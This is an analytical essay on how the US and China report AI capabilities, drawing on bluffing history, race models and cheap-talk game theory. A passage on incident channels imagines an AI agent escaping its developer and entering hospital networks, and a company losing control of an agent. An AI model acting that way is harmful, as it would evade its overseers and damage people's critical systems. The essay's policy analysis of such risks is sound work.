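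### What officials and state media said in 2026

In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The firm linked the latest fall to the September release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

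The American lead can be "the lowest on record" only in Bloomberg Intelligence's own series. The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the lead at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was still far higher. The two organisations evidently measured different things. A percentage lead is also hard to convert into months. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted by the newspaper, estimated that China was two to three months behind.

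By late November the reported gap was much wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated it at up to nine months. The article cited scores on the Artificial Analysis index of model performance of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47, or about 28% less, for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since the earlier estimate, American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index in ways that lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat. Washington had also tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Both estimates of the gap could have been accurate when they appeared.

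A 3% gap suited Beijing because it made Chinese models more attractive to foreign buyers, and readers could take it to mean that American chip controls were failing. But the figure came from a foreign research firm, not the Chinese government. China Daily also quoted Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a state research institute, who said that Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and that China lagged in original innovation. If the newspaper had been trying only to impress, it would probably have left those remarks out.

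American officials were vaguer. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* quotes Trump as saying in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and reports that his administration repeatedly stressed the need to keep the American edge. That language implies a lead but doesn't specify its size, so nobody can check it against a test. It also suits a president who wants support for AI companies at home and leverage in talks with Beijing.

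On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "distillation", training one model to imitate another. If the charge is true, some of China's progress depends on continued access to American systems, which is an argument for restricting that access. Beijing called the charge unfounded and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly, a reply that protects the reputation of Chinese companies. Both sides have clear motives for their claims, but they would have the same motives whether or not the charge was true.

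Chinese officials sometimes warn about American models rather than play them down. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. His ministry gains authority when Chinese leaders take foreign threats seriously, but tests in the United States and Britain had given him good grounds for the warning.

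### How overstating can backfire

In the talks between Washington and Beijing, the most immediate risk of overstating a capability is being asked for proof. If a government claims an extraordinary test result and then refuses to demonstrate it, the rival will suspect a bluff.

A state that overstates its capabilities also risks provoking tighter restrictions if its rival believes it. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that new models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. Officials in Washington were not ready to conclude that controls were pointless. They faced questions such as how tightly to guard access to the best American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, inside the United States. The Chinese models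 were real, but a false claim of parity would have raised the same questions if Washington had believed it. A Chinese negotiator who exaggerated to get chip controls lifted could end up with more of them.

American developers could also use such a claim to argue for more money and fewer safety delays, much as the US Air Force's forecasts supported a larger missile budget. China would then face a faster competitor without having gained any real capability. Washington runs the same risk if it exaggerates its lead and Beijing responds by spending more on chips and data centres.

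Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was mass-producing missiles worked for about two and a half years, until American estimates of the Soviet arsenal fell sharply. A government that exaggerates the capabilities of a model its companies plan to publish can bluff only until the release, when its rival can test the model. The bluff could last longer if the model stays secret, but then the government would have no way to show doubters that the model exists.

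## Why a state would understate its capabilities

Khrushchev's missile claims contributed to a faster American build-up. A government that expects a similar response has a reason to understate its capabilities. A rival that learns of a powerful AI model might try to sabotage it, cut off the government's chip supply, demand stricter limits in an agreement or speed up its own programme. A government may also want to keep a capability secret in order to use it by surprise.

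### Sabotage and attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes that the great powers use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Under this arrangement, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state would hold back because it would expect its rivals to stop it before it succeeded. The rivals could begin with spying, then corrupt a training run or attack a data centre's power supply, and bomb the site as a last resort.

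A rival's threat to attack works only if the rival knows roughly how close the state is to building the system it wants to prevent. Suppose the state's developers are six months away. An honest report brings on the attack, but a report that the system is three years away may give them time to finish. The state therefore gains most from understating its progress when it is closest to finishing, which is also when the rival most needs accurate information.

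Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a bid for dominance would be hard to hide, because satellites can see the very large data centres it would need and intelligence services could break into the developers' communications. Although they oppose any race to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also consider secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required" in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, could not detect the project or thought they could win themselves.

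It is easier for a rival to detect that a project exists than to learn what its models can do. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, and a better training method can raise a model's abilities without any new building. A state could therefore admit to the data centre but understate the test results, and its rival would have to rely on spies to find the real ones.

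It is uncertain how likely an attack would be. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which participants played governments and AI companies. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced system, and deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down. But these findings rest on what the people who ran the games remember, and the players faced no real consequences for going to war.

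Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power differently. They worry that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They report that Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains why states bluff, is less worried because he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even against superintelligence. A nuclear power that agreed with him would have less reason to attack a rival's laboratory, so the rival would have less to fear from reporting its capabilities honestly.

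### Export controls

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide a China-based company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The rule also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

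The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also takes part in the AI talks, so a Chinese official who described a strong new model there would be telling the head of a department that helps write the chip rules.

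The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to close a loophole, so it does not show that Washington was reacting to a capability finding. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) places the rule in the context of the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, so relations with Beijing may also affect how strictly Washington applies its controls.

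The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed both capitals in the spring, shows a more direct link between capability and controls. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called the model a wake-up call and urged Washington to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper attributes the small existing lead partly to loopholes in the controls. By that reasoning, Beijing would strengthen the case for tighter controls if it reported a strong Chinese model. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would gain from the restrictions it proposes, but Beijing has to take the argument into account regardless of who makes it.

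The alarm over Mythos also helped to revive the AI talks. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration had not seemed interested in them before. A government that reveals a frightening capability may therefore find its rival more willing to negotiate.

These events show a motive to understate capabilities, but they don't show that any state has misreported them. If Beijing were trying to avoid tighter controls by looking weak, we might expect its officials to complain that the controls were hurting. According to Anthropic, executives of Chinese AI companies do complain of this, while officials and state media tend to call the controls futile.

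### Limits in a future agreement

A state that expects to negotiate limits on AI may want to look weaker than it is to get easier terms. If both sides agreed to freeze their models at current levels, a state with a hidden, stronger model would keep an advantage. If an agreement required inspections above a capability threshold, a state could avoid them by reporting that its best model fell just below it.

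The Los Angeles Times described a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind the United States. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, after which American officials came to believe that their companies had lost out. But China was much poorer than the United States when it joined the trade body in 2001, so that example shows that being behind can bring concessions, but doesn't show that Beijing lied about being behind. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told the newspaper that China's lag in AI was not a deliberate strategy. He pointed to Chinese laboratory leaders who had said publicly that they lacked computing power.

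The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a state hiding a capability that an agreement forbade. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines.

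In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly information on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union's declarations, which began in 1987, listed laboratories but omitted its offensive programme. Soviet officials also falsely blamed contaminated meat for the programme's most visible accident, a 1979 anthrax release that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Meselson and colleagues later showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

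The programme came to light mainly through people who had worked in it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what he had seen. The British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. In a declaration that year, Russia acknowledged offensive work up to March 1992, but Western governments did not consider the account complete.

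The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, while the United States, which had renounced such weapons in 1969, kept to the ban. Soviet officials did not fully believe the American denials. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had thought the United States was hiding a programme too until he visited American sites in December 1991.

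Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limits to the capability of AI models, so neither has a comparable violation to hide. If limits took effect, a state that already had a model that exceeded them would face the same choice as Moscow, to give it up or leave it out of the declaration.

### A faster rival programme

A report of rapid progress may lead a rival to spend more and take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this loss of care in a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus care, wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

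Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. How much it increases depends on how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. The table shows the model's results for two teams that regard losing as no better than a disaster. Capabilities vary twice as widely in the right-hand column, so skill matters more there.

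| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, capability from 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

Two governments that exchange honest reports move from the second row to the third, because each already knows roughly what its own models can do. This makes no difference on average in the left-hand column, but it raises the danger by about nine percentage points in the right-hand column. When both capabilities are known, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, because the other team would overtake it if it took more. The leader in a close race can therefore take almost no care, while a lead larger than full care requires adds no further safety.

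In the same model, a team that is close behind could gain by understating its capability. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the follower 0.8. If both know this, the leader sets its level of care at 0.1 and wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. If the follower can convince the leader that it is only at 0.5, the leader raises its care to 0.4, which lowers its score to 0.5. The follower can then win with a level of care just under 0.3. In this case, the lie also cuts the chance of disaster to about 70%. A leader that suspected a lie would not raise its care as much.

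*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, 2023) models a race in which a lead raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The more a small lead improves that chance, the more "decisive" the race. When capabilities are revealed, teams that discover they are far apart compete less fiercely and take more care, while teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. The second effect tends to dominate in very decisive races, so disclosure raises the risk, but in less decisive races disclosure can make everyone safer.

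Whether governments should expect honest reports to speed up the AI race therefore depends on how close the two countries are and how much a small lead is worth. Anthropic believes that the lead matters a great deal, and warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures. If American officials share that view, a Chinese government that truthfully reported that it had nearly caught up could expect the United States to hurry, and an American government that reported that its lead had almost gone could expect the same of China. A government would also consider that its rival might respond to bad news by asking for an agreement, as Washington did after Mythos, but both models leave this out.

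### Keeping a capability for a surprise

In the autumn of 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to advance through North Korea towards the Chinese border. China had warned them not to, but they saw few signs that it was preparing for war. As late as November, American commanders thought that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. In fact, more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had entered Korea, marching at night and hiding by day. When General Douglas MacArthur launched his final offensive on 24 November, the Chinese army defeated it.

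*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) argues that a country that reveals its strength may get a better settlement, but will face a prepared opponent if the talks fail. If it appears weak, it will be offered less but can win more easily if war comes. The paper uses this tradeoff to explain why China, which wanted to keep the Americans away from its border in the Korean War, hid the force that might have deterred them.

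In his model, a country demands a share of a prize, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. Before fighting, the rival can buy more arms, which is worthwhile only against a strong country. Suppose the prize is $100, the extra arms cost the rival $10, and a war costs each side $5. A strong country would win 90% of the time against an unprepared rival, making war worth $85 to it, and 60% of the time against a prepared one, making war worth $55. A weak country would win only 10% of the time against an unprepared rival and 5% against a prepared one.

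In one outcome of the model with these numbers, the strong country sometimes shows its strength by demanding $75. The rival arms and rejects the demand 85% of the time, and the strong country averages $58. At other times, the strong country imitates a weak one and demands only $31. The rival accepts half the time and otherwise fights unprepared, so the strong country again averages $58. It has no reason to prefer either course, so it mixes the two. If the rival initially sees a 30% chance that the country is strong, the strong country feigns weakness a little more than half the time.

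A modest demand therefore does not prove that a country is weak. A greater reward for surprise can also make deception less common. Slantchev finds that a strong country feigns weakness less often when an unprepared rival would suffer more, because the rival then arms as a precaution even if it thinks the country is probably weak. If Washington believed that a hidden Chinese model could do catastrophic damage to US networks, it would have reason to strengthen them whatever Beijing reported, and Beijing would gain less by hiding the model.

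The Korean case fits the model, but historians disagree about what happened. Some argue that China's threat was believable and the Americans misjudged it, while others argue that Chinese leaders wanted the fight. Slantchev rejects both views.

Brendan Green and Austin Long study rivalries that last for decades, rather than crises that could end in war within weeks. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) introduces the problem of secret capabilities with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet machine built to deter an attack fails because nobody has announced it. Their fuller study, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argues that a state weighs the political gain from revealing a secret capability against the military advantage it would lose if the rival found a countermeasure. A state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could replace or that the rival would struggle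 to counter.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state need not choose between deterrence and secrecy. It can show that its forces can hit ships from a great distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. This deters the other side without helping it defend itself. He adds that total secrecy carries a military risk, because a weapon that forces never practise with in realistic conditions may fail when they need it.

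The argument for concealing AI capabilities is strongest in hacking. A model's owner can exploit the unknown software flaws it finds only until they are repaired. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws first, and with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model to itself and wanted to use it for espionage would lose the use of many flaws if it announced what the model could do.

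By Green and Long's test, that government could more safely reveal the model if it expected to find new flaws as fast as its rival fixed the old ones. It could also follow Holmes's advice and demonstrate one successful intrusion, enough to impress the rival, without disclosing which other systems the model could enter. The rival would then know the model was dangerous but still underestimate how much of its own software was vulnerable.

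## What an unverified report can still convey

Economists call a report "cheap talk" if sending it does not in itself harm the sender, it commits nobody to anything, and the receiver cannot check it. Cheap talk conveys nothing in Fearon's model of bargaining, because weak and strong countries want the same response from their rival. If weak and strong countries want different responses, a rival can learn something from a report even when the sender has a known reason to lie.

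### Crawford and Sobel's model

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much the receiver can learn. In their best-known example, a sender knows its true capability, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. After hearing the sender's message, the receiver chooses a response, *a*, such as how much to spend on its defences.

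The receiver wants its response, *a*, to equal θ. The sender wants it to equal θ + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias, which both of them know. A sender with a positive bias therefore wants the receiver to act as though the sender were stronger than it is. The receiver loses (*a* − θ)² and the sender loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so for both, one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size.

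If the bias is 0.1 and the receiver believes exact figures, a sender at 0.5 will report 0.6. Once the receiver learns to subtract 0.1, the sender will add 0.2, and so on until the figures carry no information. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges θ falls in. The receiver then responds with the middle of that range. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, but the result stands.

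The sender's own incentives fix the boundaries between the ranges. Take three neighbouring boundaries, tᵢ₋₁, tᵢ and tᵢ₊₁. A sender just below tᵢ must prefer the lower message and a sender just above it the higher one, so a sender exactly at tᵢ must be indifferent between them. The response it wants, tᵢ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses it can get:

tᵢ + *b* = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

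Multiplying by four and rearranging gives:

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

So each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width *x* and there are *N* ranges, their widths add up to *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* must be positive, *N* distinguishable messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the sender can use only two. These amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with 0.15 to the first and 0.65 to the second. A sender at 0.25 would like a response of 0.35. It has no reason to lie, because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

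The table shows how quickly the information disappears as the bias grows. The last column gives the receiver's average squared error as a share of what it would be with no message.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Squared error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 100% |

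At a bias of 0.25, a sender with no capability wants a response of 0.25. If the receiver reserved one message for the very weakest senders, it would answer that message with about 0 and the other with about 0.5, both equally far from 0.25. With any larger bias, the weakest sender would rather claim to be strong. Every sender then sends the same message, and the receiver always responds with 0.5.

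### What the model implies for a state's report

A rival should treat an exact score it cannot check as indicating only a range. Suppose Beijing were known to want a slightly stronger American response than the facts justified. If it reported that its best model solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks, Washington could conclude little more than that the model was not among the weakest. Even that is useful, because with a bias of 0.1, a single message with two possible values removes 63% of the receiver's squared error.

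The governments cannot put the boundary wherever they like. Suppose they agreed, for good technical reasons, to report whether a model was above or below 0.5, and the receiver believed the reports, responding with 0.25 to "below" and 0.75 to "above". A sender with a bias of 0.1 would claim to be above the threshold whenever its capability was above 0.4. The receiver would learn to discount the claim, which would tempt still weaker senders to make it, until "above 0.5" came to mean "above 0.3". The grades in the common grading of AI risks that Chinese commentators want on the agenda could shift in meaning in the same way, even if both governments used them honestly at first.

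A report that goes against the sender's interest is more precise than one that serves it. If a government wants to look strong, "below 0.3" narrows its capability to less than a third of the scale, while "above 0.3" leaves more than two-thirds. If it wants to look weak by the same amount, the boundary moves to 0.7, and "above 0.7" is the more precise report. A rival therefore has to know whether a government wants to look strong or weak before it can tell which of that government's reports to take more seriously.

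The sender does not gain from its bias on average. A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare shows that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's remaining uncertainty plus the square of the bias, *b*², so the sender would be better off if it could convey more. A state can therefore be worse off for having a reputation for exaggeration.

The model also always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to choose its words with care. Two governments could get stuck in it. But *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under fairly standard conditions, players who keep adjusting to each other arrive at an informative outcome. This result assumes that stronger senders never send lower messages than weaker ones, and that the receiver never responds less to a higher message.

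Nobody has measured *b* for a real government, so the model cannot predict how many messages Washington and Beijing could use.

### When the direction of the bias changes

A state's bias may depend on how capable it is. A state with weak models may exaggerate to deter attack, while one close to a breakthrough may understate its progress to avoid sabotage. In *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, Gordon (2011) calls this an inward bias, because both states want a response nearer the middle of the scale. With an outward bias, a weak state wants to look even weaker, perhaps to win concessions, and a strong one wants to look even stronger.

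In one inward case, the weakest sender wants a response 0.1 too high, the strongest wants one 0.1 too low, and the bias shrinks steadily from both ends to zero at 0.5. The indifference condition then allows three messages, with boundaries at about 0.27 and 0.73, and leaves 13% of the squared error. A constant bias of 0.05, the average size of the bias here, would leave 19%. An equilibrium with four messages, the maximum, also exists, but Gordon shows that in symmetrical cases like this one, only the equilibrium with one message fewer than the maximum is stable when the players keep adjusting to each other.

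With an inward bias, the middle range is the widest, so the receiving state learns most about very weak and very strong models. With an outward bias, it learns least about those models. Gordon showed earlier that an outward bias allows an unlimited number of messages, but the ranges are narrow only near the point where the sender doesn't want to mislead. If the weakest sender wants a response 0.1 too low and the strongest wants one 0.1 too high, the top range covers everything above about 0.71, however many messages the sender uses nearer the middle. A government that mainly wants to know about its rival's most dangerous models would therefore learn more from a rival with an inward bias.

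Removing one of a state's reasons to lie can make its reports less informative. Suppose that, in the inward case, Washington convinced Beijing that it would not punish China for having strong models, removing the bias above 0.5. Beijing would still have a reason to exaggerate below 0.5. The boundaries would move down to about 0.14 and 0.57, and the remaining error would rise from 13% to 16%. Reporting "strong" would no longer be much of an admission, so more senders of middling capability would be willing to do it. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé 2022) proves a similar result for small biases and applies it to central bankers. Reducing the bias by the same proportion at every level, however, does improve communication.

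Some states would do better not to talk. Melumad and Shibano (1991) show in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* that with enough disagreement, communication helps the receiver and hurts the sender. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a state wants a response between 0.4 and 0.6 however capable it is. If it stays silent, its rival responds with 0.5, which suits it well. If it reports "low" or "high" and the rival believes it, the rival responds with 0.25 or 0.75, and both are usually further from what the state wants. The state would therefore avoid talks about capability whether its models were weak or strong, so a refusal to talk need not mean that it is hiding a powerful model.

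So far the receiver has known which way the sender wants to mislead it, but Washington may not know whether Beijing would rather look strong or weak on a given day. Reports can still be useful in this case, because the two motives partly cancel out. If a bias of +0.1 and one of −0.1 are equally likely, the sender can still say "low" or "high" and the receiver can respond with 0.26 or 0.74. This leaves 31% of the squared error, slightly less than the 37% that remains when the receiver knows the bias is +0.1.

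### One message heard by two audiences

Other people usually hear what one government says to another. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a sender that can talk to two receivers separately or make one statement to both. Their model has only two possible truths, and the sender can speak honestly to both receivers at once if its combined gain from honesty is at least zero whichever one holds.

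Suppose a state wants its rival to think the state's AI models are weak, so that the rival does not tighten export controls, and wants foreign customers to think they are strong. The table gives invented values for what the state gains by being honest instead of lying.

| True capability | Honesty with the rival | Honesty with customers | Honesty with both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −2 | +5 | +3 |
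| Weak | +4 | −3 | +1 |

If the state reported privately to each audience, neither could believe it, because it would always tell the rival that its models were weak and tell customers that they were strong. When it makes one public report to both, the two temptations offset each other, and the state does better by being honest whether its models are strong or weak. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The result depends on the size of the stakes. If honesty with customers about a strong model were worth only 1 instead of 5, the state would gain by understating the model's strength in public too.

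A second audience can also prevent honest communication with the first, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They suggest that treaty negotiations held entirely in public might turn into empty posturing, since leaders would speak to their voters instead of to each other. Similarly, a government might tell its rival privately that one of its own companies had lost control of an AI agent, but deny it in a press conference. The private channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up could therefore carry incident alerts that neither would issue in public. Claims about commercial models, however, may be more believable when customers and rivals hear them together.

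A sender that could be honest in public may still prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Both candidates stay with the firm if they think their chances are good enough, but an honest announcement would drive one away. A state is in a similar position if its allies assume it is strong and its rival assumes it is weak. It already has the reactions it wants, and any credible statement would change one of them.

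Battaglini and Makarov tested cheap talk games in a laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*. They found that adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first, and that senders conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honesty than in those where it does not.

### Shared dangers and offensive skills

Rival states often have similar interests when one of them finds that an AI system acts outside its developer's control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident channel would probably focus on events that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. If a Chinese company's agent escaped and entered American hospital networks, both governments would want the Americans to shut it out, and neither would want them to mistake it for an attack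 by the Chinese state.

Beijing would still prefer a little less alarm than the facts deserved, and might want to spare the company some blame. If that amounted to a bias of 0.02 towards understatement, then in the model, Beijing could distinguish five levels of severity, which is enough detail for an emergency channel. The message for the worst cases would be the most precise.

Offensive cyber skill is different because the response a government wants from its rival does not depend on how good the model is. A government that plans to use the model for espionage always wants its rival to be as unprepared as possible, while one that wants to deter its rival always wants it to be as impressed as possible. According to the MIT lecture, a sender whose wishes do not depend on the truth can convey information only when it is indifferent between all the messages it sends. Each of these governments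 is indifferent only between messages that produce the same response, so its reports convey nothing.

The subject of a finding does not determine how closely the two states' interests align. A state that is behind in AI development might exaggerate a loss-of-control finding to persuade the leading state to pause, and the leading state would have reason to suspect this. Both governments may want an accurate account of how well criminals could use a published model to break into banks, even though that finding is about hacking.

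One incident can also involve both kinds of interest. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government behind a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so the label is weak evidence of intent. An accurate alert also reveals what an agent can do, but the reporting government could limit this by saying where the agent was and what it was damaging, but not how it got in. The other side could act on that information, and the sender would have less reason to distort it. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

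### Repeated exchange and reputation

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender speaks only once, and Farrell and Gibbons leave reputation out of theirs. Governments that meet regularly have another reason to be honest, because a rival that catches them lying may stop believing them.

Suppose a government gains 1 from each exchange in which its rival believes it, and values each future exchange at 90% of the one before. If it lost its rival's trust from the next exchange onwards, it would lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which adds up to 9. A lie that gained it 5 would leave it worse off if the rival were certain to discover the lie before they next met. But if there were only a 50% chance of discovery, and the loss of trust began with the tenth exchange from now, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ × 10, or about 1.7, and the lie would leave the government better off.

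Lies about secret programmes can last long enough to make this calculation realistic. American estimates exposed Khrushchev's missile claims after about two and a half years, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for about seventeen years. By the time a rival discovered that a state had misreported an unreleased AI model, newer models might have replaced it, and the decisions the report influenced would be in the past. Reputation is more useful for findings about models that a developer is about to release, since the rival can soon test them.

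Even a lie that surfaces early may not bring much punishment. Both governments benefit from an incident channel, so after a lie they would be tempted to resume using it rather than abandon it for years. A sender that expects this has less to fear from being caught. The officials who lied may also have left office, or they may plausibly claim that the false report was an honest testing error.

A good record does not prove that the next report is honest. A government planning one large lie would have reason to be honest about small matters until then. If it believed that a lead in AI would settle the rivalry for good, it would also care less about being believed afterwards. A government's record is therefore likely to be the least reliable guide to its honesty about the findings that matter most.

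Even a long series of reports may not reveal whether a state is honest. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models receivers who know neither the truth nor whether the sender is trying to mislead them. A dishonest sender can send the messages an honest one would send if the facts were different. Receivers can still disagree about the truth after an unlimited number of messages. An American official who trusted Beijing and one who did not could read the same ten years of Chinese reports and disagree as much as before.

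### What people do in experiments

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, working paper 2003, journal version 2006) tested Crawford and Sobel's theory, mainly on undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender sent a message about it, and the receiver chose a response from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the response exceeded it by a bias, *d*, which both players knew. They earned real money, and no two people played each other more than once.

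The table compares the results with the theory's predictions for its most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

| Bias *d* | Rounds observed | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, actual | Number and response, predicted | Number and response, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
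| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Senders conveyed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they conveyed more than it allows at every bias except the smallest. At the largest bias, where the theory predicts that messages will be worthless, senders chose "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the true number in those rounds averaged about 6. They chose "1", the message least in their interest, only 31 times, and the number was 1 in 61% of those cases.

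Receivers did not always benefit from this extra honesty. At the largest bias they trusted the senders too much and averaged about 66 points, when they could have expected about 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. For one 31-round session at that bias, Cai and Wang calculated what receivers could expect, given how the senders behaved. A receiver who believed every message would average 58 points, one who ignored them all would average 72, and one who discounted them correctly would average 77. Correct discounting meant responding to a "9" with 6 and to a "7" with 4.

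Cai and Wang classed 2 of the 32 senders in that session as truth-tellers, 8 as people who inflated the number by roughly the amount of the bias, and 10 as people who usually sent "9" whatever the truth. Another 4 came close to the best possible reply to the receivers they faced, and 8 followed no clear pattern. The messages were informative largely because senders exaggerated in different ways and some exaggerated less than they could have.

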